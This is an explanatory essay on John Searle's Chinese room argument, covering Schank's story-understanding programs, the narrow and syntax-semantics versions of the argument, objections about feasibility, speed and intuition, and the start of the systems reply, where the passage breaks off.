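# The Chinese room argument: whether it is coherent, and what it shows about understanding in brains and computers

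## What does the Chinese room argument say, and what is it meant to refute?

The Chinese room argument is meant to refute the view that a computer could understand language just by running the right program. The American philosopher John Searle published it in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). In his thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room, follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, and sends out answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would understand none either, and that nothing understands a language merely because it runs a program.

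The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed the article with 27 commentaries and a response from Searle. In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad (2001), the journal's editor, looked back on two decades of replies. His impression was that the great majority of writers thought the argument wrong, including many who agreed that computers do not understand. Philosophers have reached no consensus since. Searle died on 17 September 2025, as Kuhn (2025) records in *John Searle (1932-2025)*.

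### The programs at Yale

Searle's immediate target was a set of programs written by the computer scientist Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale University. The programs took in short stories and answered questions about them, including questions whose answers were not stated in the stories. In Searle's example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader asked whether he ate the hamburger will answer that he did not, although this isn't stated in the story. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and gives the waitress a large tip, the reader will answer that he ate it.

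One of the Yale programs, SAM (Script Applier Mechanism), managed this with what Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson called scripts, which are stored outlines of routine situations. In the restaurant script, a customer comes in, sits down, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and there are slots for the waiter, the meal and the check. SAM translated each sentence of a story into a standard notation, matched the result against the script, and filled in the events that the story had skipped. It then answered questions from the completed version. In one test story, John orders a lobster, gets quick service, leaves a large tip and goes. Asked whether John paid the bill, SAM replied that he had, although the story never mentions payment. The program had scripts for restaurants, buses and subways, and could produce its paraphrases in Chinese as well as English.

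Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, described SAM as "capable of using scripts to understand". They also meant scripts as a hypothesis about people. In Bower's (1979) version, each person has learned hundreds of these stereotyped routines and uses them to fill in what a story leaves unsaid. Searle attacked both the claim that the machine literally understands the story and the claim that what the machine and its program do explains how human beings understand it.

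The argument is better read as an attack on a position than on Schank, since Searle added in a footnote that he was not accusing Schank himself of holding either claim. Schank granted that no program from his group truly understood anything yet, but insisted that the script theory did explain human abilities, since psychologists had tested it on human subjects.

Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the view that running the right program is enough to make a computer literally understand. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, whether or not they have minds. A psychologist who writes a program to test whether a theory of story-reading is coherent is doing weak AI, and Searle did not object to that. He thought his argument did not depend on the details of SAM and applied equally to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which carried out English commands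 in a simulated world of toy blocks, to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist, and to any simulation of the mind on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

### Programs and what runs them

Strong AI is a claim about programs. A program is a set of formal instructions that one can specify independently of the machine that carries them out. For example, a child with a pencil can follow the school method for long division, and so can a suitable machine. An implementation of a program is a physical process whose causal steps match those the program specifies, including the steps it would take on other inputs. A calculator that shows 4 when someone types in 2 + 2 implements a program for addition, because it would have shown 7 for 3 + 4. A sheet of paper with "2 + 2 = 4" printed on it doesn't implement the program, because it can't respond to other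 inputs.

A person can implement a program too, without knowing what it is for. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing described a chess program he had written for a "paper machine", meaning a person following written instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols going in and out are chess moves. Searle's room is a paper machine for Chinese. The same entry describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

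Strong AI draws on a broader theory called functionalism, which holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role. In the same way, anything that holds a door open is a doorstop, whether it is a rubber wedge or a pile of books. Computationalism is the form of functionalism on which the relevant causal roles are steps in a computation. For a computationalist, understanding the hamburger story might consist in something like what SAM does, on a far larger scale, and it would make no difference whether neurons or transistors did it.

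Harnad complains that hardly anyone recognised their own opinion under the label "strong AI", and he recasts the target as computationalism, the view that mental states are implementations of the right programs, whatever the physical details. This is a better target than the claim that the mind is simply a program, because it concerns programs that are running. Computationalists can agree that a program sitting unused on a disk does not think. The recast argument is not aimed at functionalists who are not computationalists. They may hold, for instance, that the causal role of a thought about hamburgers includes dealings with actual hamburgers, which no computation supplies on its own.

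### The scenario of 1980

Searle proposes to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked the way the theory describes. So he puts himself in the computer's place. He is alone in a locked room. He reads no Chinese and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. This report calls whoever does his job the operator. Chinese symbols reach the operator in three batches:

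1. A large batch of Chinese writing, with no explanation.
2. More Chinese writing, along with rules in English for correlating it with the first batch. The rules are formal, in the sense that the operator can apply them by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.
3. Still more Chinese symbols, with further English rules. These connect the new symbols to the earlier batches and tell the operator which shapes to hand back in response to which.

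Unknown to the operator, the people outside call the first batch "a script", the second "a story" and the third "questions". They call what the operator hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program". Each part of the arrangement matches a part of SAM, with a human being in place of the processor.

Searle then supposes that the operator becomes so quick with the rules, and the programmers so skilled at writing them, that nobody outside can tell the answers from those of a native speaker. No program at Yale came close to this. Granting his opponents this level of performance makes Searle's argument more ambitious. If he is right, even a great improvement on the crude software of the 1970s would not produce understanding.

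The people outside also send in stories and questions in English, which the operator, a native English speaker, answers. To the people outside, his English and Chinese answers are equally good. But he answers in English by understanding the words, and in Chinese by matching shapes.

The English questions serve as a control. The same person, in the same room, answers equally well in both languages, so neither poor performance nor a dull operator can explain the missing understanding. The comparison also bears on the Turing test, Turing's 1950 proposal that a computer which can pass for human in a typed conversation should count as intelligent. The operator would pass in both languages but, on Searle's telling, understands only English. Later retellings tend to be simpler. The version in Scientific American (1990) drops the batches and gives the operator baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule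 book.

Searle uses the scenario against two claims about Schank's programs, that they literally understand stories and that they explain how people understand them. Against the first, he says that the operator has the inputs, the outputs and any program you like, yet understands nothing of the Chinese stories. Against the second, he argues that if the program can run without any understanding, it is not sufficient for understanding. He allows that it might still be part of what happens when a person understands a story. He says he has not shown this to be false, but that nobody has given the slightest reason to believe it. The view that scripts are one ingredient of reading is therefore largely unaffected.

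### The narrow argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extracts a short argument from the story, aimed only at strong AI. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. If strong AI is true, then for some program C for conversing in Chinese, whatever runs C comes to understand Chinese by running it.
2. I could run C without coming to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

The first premise only states what strong AI means. The thought experiment is meant to support the second premise, that a person could run the program without understanding Chinese.

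Strong AI is the claim that running the right program is sufficient for understanding, so one case in which something runs that program without understanding is enough to refute it. Harnad similarly argues that computationalists hold all implementations of a program to be mentally equivalent, so if one implementation lacks understanding, they cannot say that the others understand because of the program.

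Taken strictly, the narrow argument leaves open that some machine running program C does understand Chinese, because of something about the machine other than C. Searle goes further and says that Schank's computer understands nothing at all, because it has nothing the operator lacks. This is a separate claim, which the three lines above do not contain. It may well be true of SAM, but it needs its own defence for machines in general.

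Nobody has ever run C by hand, so premise 2 is about what a person *could* do, and strong AI must accordingly be a claim about every possible implementation, not only existing machines. The premise must also hold for every program that a defender of strong AI might propose, since showing that one bad program fails to produce understanding would not refute strong AI. Searle accepts this requirement when he says that the operator may have any formal program you like.

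It is also unclear what runs C. According to the first premise, whatever system runs the program understands Chinese, while the second premise is about a person. If the system is the operator together with the rules and the paper, the two premises are about different things. This is the basis of the systems reply, the objection that the whole system understands Chinese although the operator does not. Schank's own usage does not settle which thing understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the title of a 1978 paper of his attributes understanding to the computer, while the text attributes it to the program.

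### The general argument

In 1984 Searle gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a series of radio talks for a general audience, and published the book *Minds, Brains and Science*. In the second lecture, *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, Searle (1984) argues against a broader target than before. He describes it as the prevailing view in philosophy, psychology and artificial intelligence, which stresses the analogies between the brain and a digital computer. The argument he uses here involves neither Chinese nor a room.

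It needs some vocabulary. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them by shape alone; "whenever you see this mark, write that one" is a rule of syntax. Semantics is what symbols or mental states mean or refer to, as the word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. With these terms the argument goes as follows:

1. Programs are formal: syntax is all there is to their definition.
2. Minds have contents, which is to say that they have semantics.
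3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore no program is by itself sufficient for a mind.

Searle takes the premise that programs are formal from the definition of a program, and he regards the premise about minds as plain fact. His 1980 example is the belief that it is raining. It is that belief because of its content, not because of any particular shape, since people can express it in any number of languages, each with a different string of marks.

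The argument depends mainly on premise 3, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, which the room is meant to support. The operator has all the syntax but doesn't know what any of the Chinese symbols mean. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle says the earlier argument showed that a program's formal syntax does not guarantee the presence of mental contents. Elsewhere he calls the premise a simple logical truth, which is a rather different way of supporting it. If the premise is a logical truth, the room only illustrates it and the argument could do without the room. If the room is the evidence, a principle about all syntax rests on one imagined case, and any doubt about the case is a doubt about the principle. There is also the question, discussed later, of whether a running program has only syntax.

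The narrow and general arguments often share a name, but they can fail separately. The narrow one concludes that running a program does not suffice for understanding Chinese. The general one concludes that it does not suffice for having any mental state, including a pain or a wish. Someone could accept the narrow conclusion and still think that a program suffices for some simpler mental state. Someone who rejects the narrow argument because they think understanding should be sought in the whole system rather than in the operator might still agree that syntax alone never amounts to meaning.

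### What Searle did and did not conclude

The 1980 article has an abstract that lays out its claims as five propositions, and they are about intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about Paris is about Paris. It is a technical term and has no special connection with intending to do things. Searle's propositions, in paraphrase, are these:

1. Brains cause intentionality: people and animals have thoughts about things because of the way their brains work.
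2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
3. So brains do not produce intentionality by running a program.
4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to those of the brain.
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs; they would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain.

The Chinese room thought experiment bears only on proposition 2, that running a program is not sufficient for intentionality. Searle assumes as fact, without argument, that brains cause intentionality, and combines this with proposition 2 to conclude that they don't do so by running a program. He calls proposition 4, that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, a trivial consequence of his assumption. It is trivial only if "equal" means no more than "enough to produce intentionality",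 because something else could produce intentionality without resembling a brain in its causes and effects generally. On that reading, an engineer could not use the proposition to work out what to build, and what the brain's powers are remains an open question.

The abstract also makes a somewhat broader claim than the story, which is about understanding Chinese, while the abstract covers intentionality of every sort. The operator has plenty of intentionality, since he understands the English rules, but the program gives him no thoughts about the hamburgers in the Chinese stories. Searle connects understanding to intentionality by saying that understanding implies having intentional states. This is reasonable, but it means that the case shows a lack of particular intentional states, not of intentionality altogether. By 2010 he was also stating the conclusion in terms of consciousness, which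 the original argument does not directly support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In a series of questions and answers near the end of the 1980 article, Searle explains what he is not denying. He says that machines can obviously think, since human beings are machines of a sort and they think. A machine built by people could also think if it duplicated the relevant causes. It might not even need the same chemistry. Searle allows that Martians could have minds made of different stuff, and he compares this with the empirical question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. He even accepts that a digital computer can think in one sense. If a digital computer is anything that can correctly be described as running some program, then people are digital computers, and they think.

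Searle answers no only to the question of whether something could think *solely* by virtue of running the right program. Searle (1990), in *Is the brain’s mind a computer program?*, again separates this question, which concerns the abstract properties of programs, from whether a machine can think, which concerns what physical systems can do. He also separates it from whether a computer could simulate the workings of a brain. He objects only to mistaking a simulation for the real thing, and remarked in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched.

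Summaries of the argument often omit these qualifications. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) described it as an argument that AI could never be conscious, which the 1980 article does not claim. The article's conclusion allows for an artificial system that understands Chinese, as long as something more than its program is responsible for that understanding.

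## Can the imagined case be coherently described, and should we trust our judgement of it?

Critics who call the Chinese room argument incoherent may mean any of four things:

1. The case is impossible. No person could do what the operator does.
2. The description contradicts itself. The things Searle asks his readers to suppose cannot all be true together.
3. The conclusion does not follow, even if the case is possible.
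4. The key word, "understand", has no fixed sense, so there is no definite claim for the case to refute.

A critic's wording doesn't always make clear which objection he is making. Rosenfelder, in *Understanding the Chinese Room*, calls the argument an "infuriatingly incoherent bit of propaganda", but his main complaint is that the conclusion does not follow. He thinks Searle notices something about the processor and presents it as a finding about the program. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, makes a similar charge, calling the argument "logically and scientifically a dud". The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Searle is only exploring how English speakers use the word "understand".

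The computer scientist Robert Damper objects that the case is too far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that his 2001 talk dismissed the argument as useless. "Useless" is the encyclopedia's word, but Damper did say that a program able to pass the Turing test in Chinese was science fiction, and he asked what anyone could learn from "such a fanciful conception". Yet the talk's abstract, *Thought Experiments can be Harmful*, also describes thought experiments as an inescapable part of science. In a later article, *Dead but Not Yet Buried*, Damper grants that the debate has been "somewhat useful", because it forced Searle's opponents to sharpen their replies. The forum post *AI prediction case study 3* contends, as Searle would agree, that the argument is no help in predicting what AI will do, because it puts no limit on how well a machine can perform.

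Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese, wrote in 2024 that the argument proved nothing "useful or conclusive" about AI. His Language Log post, *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, comes closest to charging that the description is incoherent. Mair asks who taught the computer Chinese, who put the door there, and who translates between Chinese and English. But he was working from Wikipedia's summary, which puts a computer in one room and a person in another. A commenter pointed out that in Searle's article the person is alone in a room with the program. The question about translation also misses the point of the story, since the operator never finds out what the symbols mean precisely because nobody in the room translates anything.

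The charges of impossibility and contradiction are about the imagined case itself, and they come before any question about what follows from it.

### A phrase book or a program?

It is natural to picture the rulebook as an enormous phrase book. The operator looks up the incoming string of characters and copies out the reply that stands next to it. No such book could exist. Suppose that the people outside use only 3,000 different characters and that every message is exactly 20 characters long. The number of possible messages is then

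3,000²⁰ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁶⁹.

Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only one in a billion billion made sense, a book that left out the rest would still need about 3.5 × 10⁵¹ entries, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth (around 10⁵⁰).

Even this book would fail at the second message, because a good reply often depends on what came earlier. Damper's example is the question "what was the question that I asked just before the last one?" To answer from a table, the operator would need a separate entry for every possible conversation up to that point, and two messages of 20 characters already require about 1.2 × 10¹³⁹ entries. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) calculates that conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 would require 10⁴⁰⁰ entries. A machine that answers from such a table is called a Blockhead, after the philosopher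 Ned Block, who imagined one in 1981. It would pass the Turing test, but few people would say that it understood anything.

So the rulebook has to be a program with a memory. It must include rules for writing marks on scratch paper, turning to other pages, and comparing a new symbol with something the operator noted down three messages ago. Searle allows for this, since his fuller list of the room's contents includes scratch paper, pencils and "data banks" of symbols. Choi argues for the same conclusion from arithmetic. Someone outside can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite book must contain a method of multiplying rather than a list of answers. Choi's argument requires more of the room than Searle did, because the room only has to match a native speaker, and no native speaker can multiply numbers with a billion digits.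 The count of 20-character strings supports the same conclusion without appealing to infinity.

The difference matters because a judgement about a phrase book may not apply to a program. Computationalists care about how a system arrives at its answers, and most would agree that a phrase book understands nothing. Searle's wording encourages readers to picture a phrase book. In his 1990 version, a typical rule is to take a "squiggle-squiggle" sign from one basket and put it next to a "squoggle-squoggle" sign from another. Rosenfelder remarks that this kind of rule belongs in a translation program of the 1950s. A program like Schank's would have rules more like "open the book called 'Restaurant procedures' and turn to the section on waiters".

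If the rule included that title, an operator who kept turning to a section on waiters would soon guess that the Chinese story was set in a restaurant. Searle can replace the title with a page reference, such as page 412 of volume 9, because a computer runs a program in exactly the same way after a programmer has renamed everything in it. Rosenfelder suggests that programmers write BLITBLATT instead of OWNER for a different reason, which is to avoid crediting the machine with their own knowledge of English.

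Even if the operator picked up some Chinese by guesswork or codebreaking, this would not support strong AI. Strong AI is the claim that he would understand Chinese *by* running the program, and guesswork and codebreaking are not part of running it.

### Does it matter that nobody could do it?

A patient person could work through Schank's own program by hand, since Rosenfelder guesses that it had a few thousand lines of code. But Searle supposed that the answers were as good as a native speaker's, and a program that good would be far larger. Rosenfelder assumed that it would have to be about as complicated as a brain. He allowed one three-line rule for each of ten billion neurons, which came to 200,000 volumes of 1,000 pages each, or six miles of shelves. In 2026 he added a better estimate of 86 billion neurons, which raises the total to about 1.7 million volumes.

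Large language models now allow an estimate based on programs that really do converse in Chinese. A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. It produces its reply one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text, such as a Chinese character or two. For each token the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every parameter, the parameters being the numbers that the model acquired in training. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about

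2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

An operator who did one operation every second, without sleeping, would need about 4,400 years to produce one token and nearly 90,000 years to produce a reply of 20 tokens. Most people would take even longer, because they can't multiply two long decimals in a second.

Damper's charge of science fiction thus had two parts, and only one still holds. Programs that hold fluent conversations in Chinese now exist, but no person will ever be able to run one by hand.

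This objection would be fatal only if Searle were proposing an actual experiment. He is arguing against strong AI, which is itself a claim about every possible implementation of a program, including one by a very slow clerk. Someone who replies that the clerk doesn't count because he would die before finishing the first character has added a condition that was not in the program. Searle can also make the clerk immortal and give him endless paper and correspondents willing to wait, all without contradiction. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whom Damper discusses, holds that a thought experiment is not flawed just because it is bizarre, and that a critic has to show that the case is impossible in the right way. John Preston, who also thinks the complaint misguided, compares the room with Einstein's question about what we would observe if we rode on the front of a beam of light.

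Damper answers the comparison with Einstein by arguing that physicists have a sound theory for working out what would follow in an imagined situation, while philosophers of mind do not. Searle claims to know what it would be like to be the operator, but Damper thinks nobody can know this, any more than anybody knows what it is like to be a bat. Damper mentions French (2000), in *The Chinese Room*, as another critic who takes the unreality of the scenario seriously.

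The comparison with the bat doesn't extend to the operator's knowledge of Chinese. Nobody knows how 4,400 years of arithmetic would feel, but we can find out whether he understood the story by asking him in English whether the man ate the hamburger. He wouldn't know, because he wouldn't have learned it from his work.

Damper has a stronger objection, which is that the thought experiment has a fault Sorensen calls "undersupposing". The inventor of a thought experiment leaves out too much, and readers fill in the gaps differently but argue as if they had all imagined the same thing. Searle doesn't say how the program represents hamburgers, keeps track of a conversation, or copes with a question nobody foresaw. He might answer that his opponents should supply these details, and that his argument covers any program they like. But then the judgement that there is no understanding has to hold for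 every program, including ones nobody has thought of yet. It is easy to be confident that the operator doesn't understand, because his job is the same with every program, but much harder to be confident that nothing else in the room does, since that might depend on the details Searle left out.

There may also be processes that no clerk could carry out even with unlimited time. A Turing machine only takes steps that a person could take with pencil and paper, and Jack Copeland points out that the brain might have basic operations of some other kind. In his 1938 Princeton thesis, Turing described imaginary machines, called O-machines, that can find values of functions no Turing machine can compute. Mark Sprevak argued in 2007 that if the brain is an O-machine, the Chinese room argument fails against a functionalist who says people think this way. There is little reason to believe that brains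 are like this, and the possibility doesn't protect the view Searle attacked, which was about programs for ordinary computers.

### Does the operator really run the program?

Some critics think the description itself is at fault. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2002 that a system with the apparent ability to understand Chinese would have to understand it, so Searle contradicts himself by describing a machine that speaks Chinese without understanding it. This would be a contradiction only if understanding were just producing the right answers. Computationalists do not generally believe that, and Block's table shows why. Kurzweil may be right that any program good enough to pass for a native speaker would understand Chinese, but he needs an argument for it, because the opposite is not obviously absurd.

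Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, had a subtler objection. In 1980 he had agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough to give something the brain's beliefs, and he thought it also needed the right kind of causal connection with the world. In "Yin and Yang in the Chinese Room" (1991), he instead denied that the operator runs the program at all.

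Fodor's reason concerned how one symbol leads to the next. In a computer, a stored symbol directly causes the next step. In the room, a man sees the symbol, looks up a rule and follows it. Fodor proposed to define running a program so that each symbol must be the immediate cause of its effect. By that definition, the room is not running the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs, so it would not show whether something that did run that program would understand Chinese.

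According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle called Fodor's objection "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms he had met. He said Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out.

Searle has the stronger argument in this exchange. An operator who reliably follows the rules would take the right steps on any input, which is all that implementing a program requires. During the Second World War Turing wrote instructions in English for human "computers", the clerks who did calculations for the codebreakers, and it would be odd to say that those clerks were not computing. Electronic computers also have plenty of machinery between one symbol and the next, so Fodor would have to explain why a man in between prevents the program from being implemented when a thousand transistors do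 not. If it matters how the steps come about, and not only which steps they are, then the program is not enough by itself, which is very close to what Searle was trying to prove.

Still, the objection shows what the man contributes to the argument. If Searle replaced him with a mechanical arm that turned pages and stamped cards, the room would be a slow computer, and Fodor's objection would be much weaker. But there would be nobody inside to report that he understood nothing. Readers would have to look at the machinery and judge for themselves that it didn't understand, as philosophers had long been asking them to do.

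### Mills, stadiums and telephones

In 1714 the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception cannot belong to a machine and must belong to a substance without parts.

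Searle can't use the argument in this form, because he believes that the brain is a machine and that it understands. A visitor to an enlarged brain would see neurons releasing chemicals but no understanding anywhere. So failing to see understanding among the parts doesn't show that it is absent. Leibniz's visitor only observes the machine, so Searle strengthens the argument by having the person inside carry out the program himself.

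Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, had already come close to this in his story of the students in the stadium (Center for Consciousness Studies, *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion*, 2018). Each person in the stadium plays a single component, such as a memory cell, according to Daily Nous' *Did a Story about a Computer Made of Humans Scoop Searle*. Unlike the mill, the stadium performs a task involving language, and its parts are people who can say what they understand. A student asked whether he knows Portuguese will say no. The story's main character decides that even a perfect simulation of machine thinking "is not the thinking process itself". An easy reply is that each student did only a tiny part of the work, so nobody should have expected any of them to understand the sentence. That reply isn't available against Searle's version, in which a single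 operator carries out every step.

In Block's nation of China case, from 1978, every citizen gets a list of telephone numbers. When a citizen's phone rings, he or she calls the people on the list, whose phones ring in turn. Nobody needs to say anything, and the case has no connection with the Chinese language. The lists are arranged so that the pattern of calls copies the pattern of firing among the neurons of someone in pain. (With a population of 1.4 billion, each citizen would have to stand in for about sixty neurons.) Block asked whether the nation as a whole could plausibly be in pain when none of its citizens was. He was mainly interested in feeling, and his target was functionalism in general. Because his case copies the organisation of a brain instead of using a rulebook for conversation, a functionalist can't dismiss it by saying that the program was of the wrong sort.

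All of these cases invite the same reaction, but in 1984 the philosopher David Cole described one that invites the opposite reaction. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and aware of what it was doing. The neurons would find it hard to believe that their chemical and electrical activity added up to somebody who understood English. Cole's case is as fanciful as Searle's, but we know that the neurons would be wrong, because Cole does understand English.

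Searle's operator is better placed than one of Cole's neurons, since he deals with every step and not just his own. In *Searle's Inside Man*, the pseudonymous blogger Zinbiel thinks this is why so many people find the story persuasive, because it seems that nothing in the program could be hidden from the operator. But he sees it one small step at a time and forgets nearly all of it immediately. Zinbiel compares this to reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time. Whether we can still infer anything about the rest of the room from the operator's ignorance is a separate question.

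### Pumping intuitions

In his 1980 reply to Searle, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he had come up with while discussing the argument with Douglas Hofstadter. It means a story that persuades more through the judgement it prompts in the reader than through explicit steps of reasoning. Intuition pumps are not necessarily bad, and Dennett later used the term in the title of a book of recommended tools for thinking. But he thought this one misled people, and in 2013 he was still calling the argument "clearly fallacious".

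One way to test an intuition pump is to change details that shouldn't matter and see whether the judgement changes. Rosenfelder swaps the languages. In his version, a lively woman called CR turns out to be a program for chatting in English, which a Chinese student who knows no English is running by hand from rules in Chinese. Rosenfelder suspects that Searle's story is more convincing than it should be, partly because most Western readers find Chinese characters baffling. The student still doesn't know any English, so the swap doesn't change the judgement about the operator. The judgement that there is no understanding anywhere seems less secure, at least for a reader who has first imagined getting to know CR. That judgement also seems to depend on how much paper the reader imagines. Searle finds it absurd that a man together with some "bits of paper" might understand Chinese when the man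 alone doesn't. The idea is still strange if the paper fills a library with six miles of shelves, but it is no longer obviously absurd.

Another detail we can change is speed. A computer that produces 50 tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter model does the operator's work about seven trillion times faster than he does. Dennett argued in "Fast Thinking" (1987) that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex it is. Pinker thinks the slowness affects our judgement of the case. He borrowed an example from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and wrongly decides that light can't be electromagnetic waves. Pinker thinks Searle has likewise slowed the process down until we no longer recognise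 it as understanding.

Tim Maudlin disagreed with Dennett in 1989, concluding that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle was writing about understanding, not quick thinking. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, it wouldn't follow that we don't understand our own languages. Maudlin seems right, and strong AI depends on his being right. If understanding required a certain speed, two machines could run the same program and only the faster one would understand, so the program would not be sufficient for understanding. Pinker's point is unaffected, because it doesn't make speed part of understanding. It gives us a reason to distrust our reaction to a very slow system, but no reason to think that a fast one would understand.

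### When should a judgement give way?

Block agreed that Searle's argument gets its force from intuitions that certain things do not think, but he argued in his 1980 commentary that such intuitions can be overruled, and sometimes should be. For example, people stopped classing whales as fish, despite how whales look and live, because they had a better classification based on how animals work and where they come from. Block suggested that certain robots might similarly turn out to belong to the same natural kind as human beings, a grouping that exists in nature rather than only in our habits of speech. We might then have to adjust our concept of understanding to fit. Jerome Wakefield made the related point in 2003 that a computational account of meaning is a scientific theory, and that the evidence for it is how much it explains, not how well it agrees with what people thought beforehand.

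Block's view of when we should give up an intuition is reasonable, but it doesn't show that we should give up this one. Zoologists had the theory before they asked anyone to stop calling whales fish. Searle complained in 1980 that nobody had given any reason to think that understanding was a matter of running a program. If he was right, there was not yet a supported theory to justify giving up the intuition. Block's point is better as a warning against treating the room as a proof. An intuition may be a good reason to doubt a theory that has little support, but no longer be one once the theory is well supported.

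Searle wrote that there are clear cases of understanding and clear cases of its absence, and that these "are all I need for this argument". He counted his car, his adding machine and himself while running the Chinese program as clear cases of its absence. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories in English, in French less well, in German less well still, and in Chinese not at all. He also accepted that there are borderline cases, in which it is up to us whether to use the word "understanding".

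Damper asks why, if the case is so clear, people have argued about it for decades. He remembers learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child and feeling that he understood multiplication better the more he used them. Perhaps following rules can gradually become understanding. Hauser objects to Searle's step from "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing" to the conclusion that he in fact understands nothing, because a person might understand without being aware of it.

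Neither doubt much weakens Searle's claim about the operator. The child learning his tables already knows what the numbers are and can check that three rows of four buttons make twelve, whereas the operator has nothing to check his symbols against. The operator also can't retell the story in English, say who was in it, or pick out a hamburger when someone shows him the Chinese word, so the claim doesn't depend on how things seem to him. If he has some hidden understanding that affects only his symbol work, it is doubtful that the understanding is *his*.

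The operator is therefore as clear a case as Searle needs. But Searle also says that the understanding of Schank's computer is "zero", arguing that the computer has nothing that he lacked in the room. The objections about size, speed and missing detail challenge only this second judgement, which is about the computer rather than the operator.

A 2020 survey asked philosophers "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?", which did not separate the two judgements. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 67.12% (692) of the 1,031 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.85% (184) accepted or leaned towards "understands", and 15.13% gave some other answer. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 23% of the 7,685 philosophers they invited completed the survey. They put the Chinese room question, one of 60 additional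 questions, to a randomly chosen sixth of the respondents. Most of the others who answered it had volunteered to do extra questions, so Bourget and Chalmers warn of possible selection bias.

The survey question doesn't specify whether it is about the operator's understanding or the whole room's. It also isn't about whether Searle's argument works. This may be why the result looks so different from Harnad's impression that most people who write about the argument reject it. The Churchlands, for example, think that the room doesn't understand Chinese and that the argument is a bad one. In the same survey, 39% of those who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected or leaned against it. Consciousness may not be the same as understanding, but many philosophers probably said that the room doesn't understand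 and still expect that some machines will have minds.

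## If the person in the room does not understand Chinese, does it follow that nothing there does?

No, it doesn't follow. Searle has good reason to say that the operator understands no Chinese, but the operator is only one part of the room, and a whole can have properties that a part lacks. Critics who make this point say that Searle looked for understanding at the wrong level of description. Some of them also claim that the room as a whole does understand Chinese, which is much harder to defend.

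A level of description is one of several ways of describing the same thing. In a motorway traffic jam, every car either stands still or creeps forward, but the jam usually travels backwards, because cars join it at the rear while others leave at the front. If a driver checked every car, found none in reverse, and concluded that nothing there was moving backwards, he would be wrong about the jam, even though it consists only of cars.

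The room also has more than one correct description. In one, a man compares shapes and copies them onto cards. In another, a conversation takes place in which somebody outside asks about a burned hamburger and gets a sensible answer. The man's report that he understands nothing belongs to the first description.

### The operator as a processor

Searle described the systems reply, which he had heard at Berkeley, as the view that the person is "merely part of a whole system" and that the whole system understands the story. The system also includes a large ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and banks of Chinese symbols. In an ordinary computer, similarly, a processor carries out the instructions while the program and nearly all the data sit in memory. The philosopher Georges Rey wrote in 1986 that the person in the room is just the processor. Ned Block, in a passage reproduced in Texas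 A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, remarks that a computer's processor is one chip among many. Block expects that if people ever build computers that think, the thinking will be done by the whole system and not by the processor.

A change of shift shows how little the operator contributes to the conversation. Suppose a woman outside mentions at noon, in Chinese, that her brother is ill. At six the operator goes home and a colleague takes over. At seven the woman receives a message asking how her brother is, because the first operator's notes are still there and the new one follows a rule to check them. She notices no change. But if the first operator had stayed and someone had replaced the rulebook and the notes, she might have thought she was talking to a stranger.

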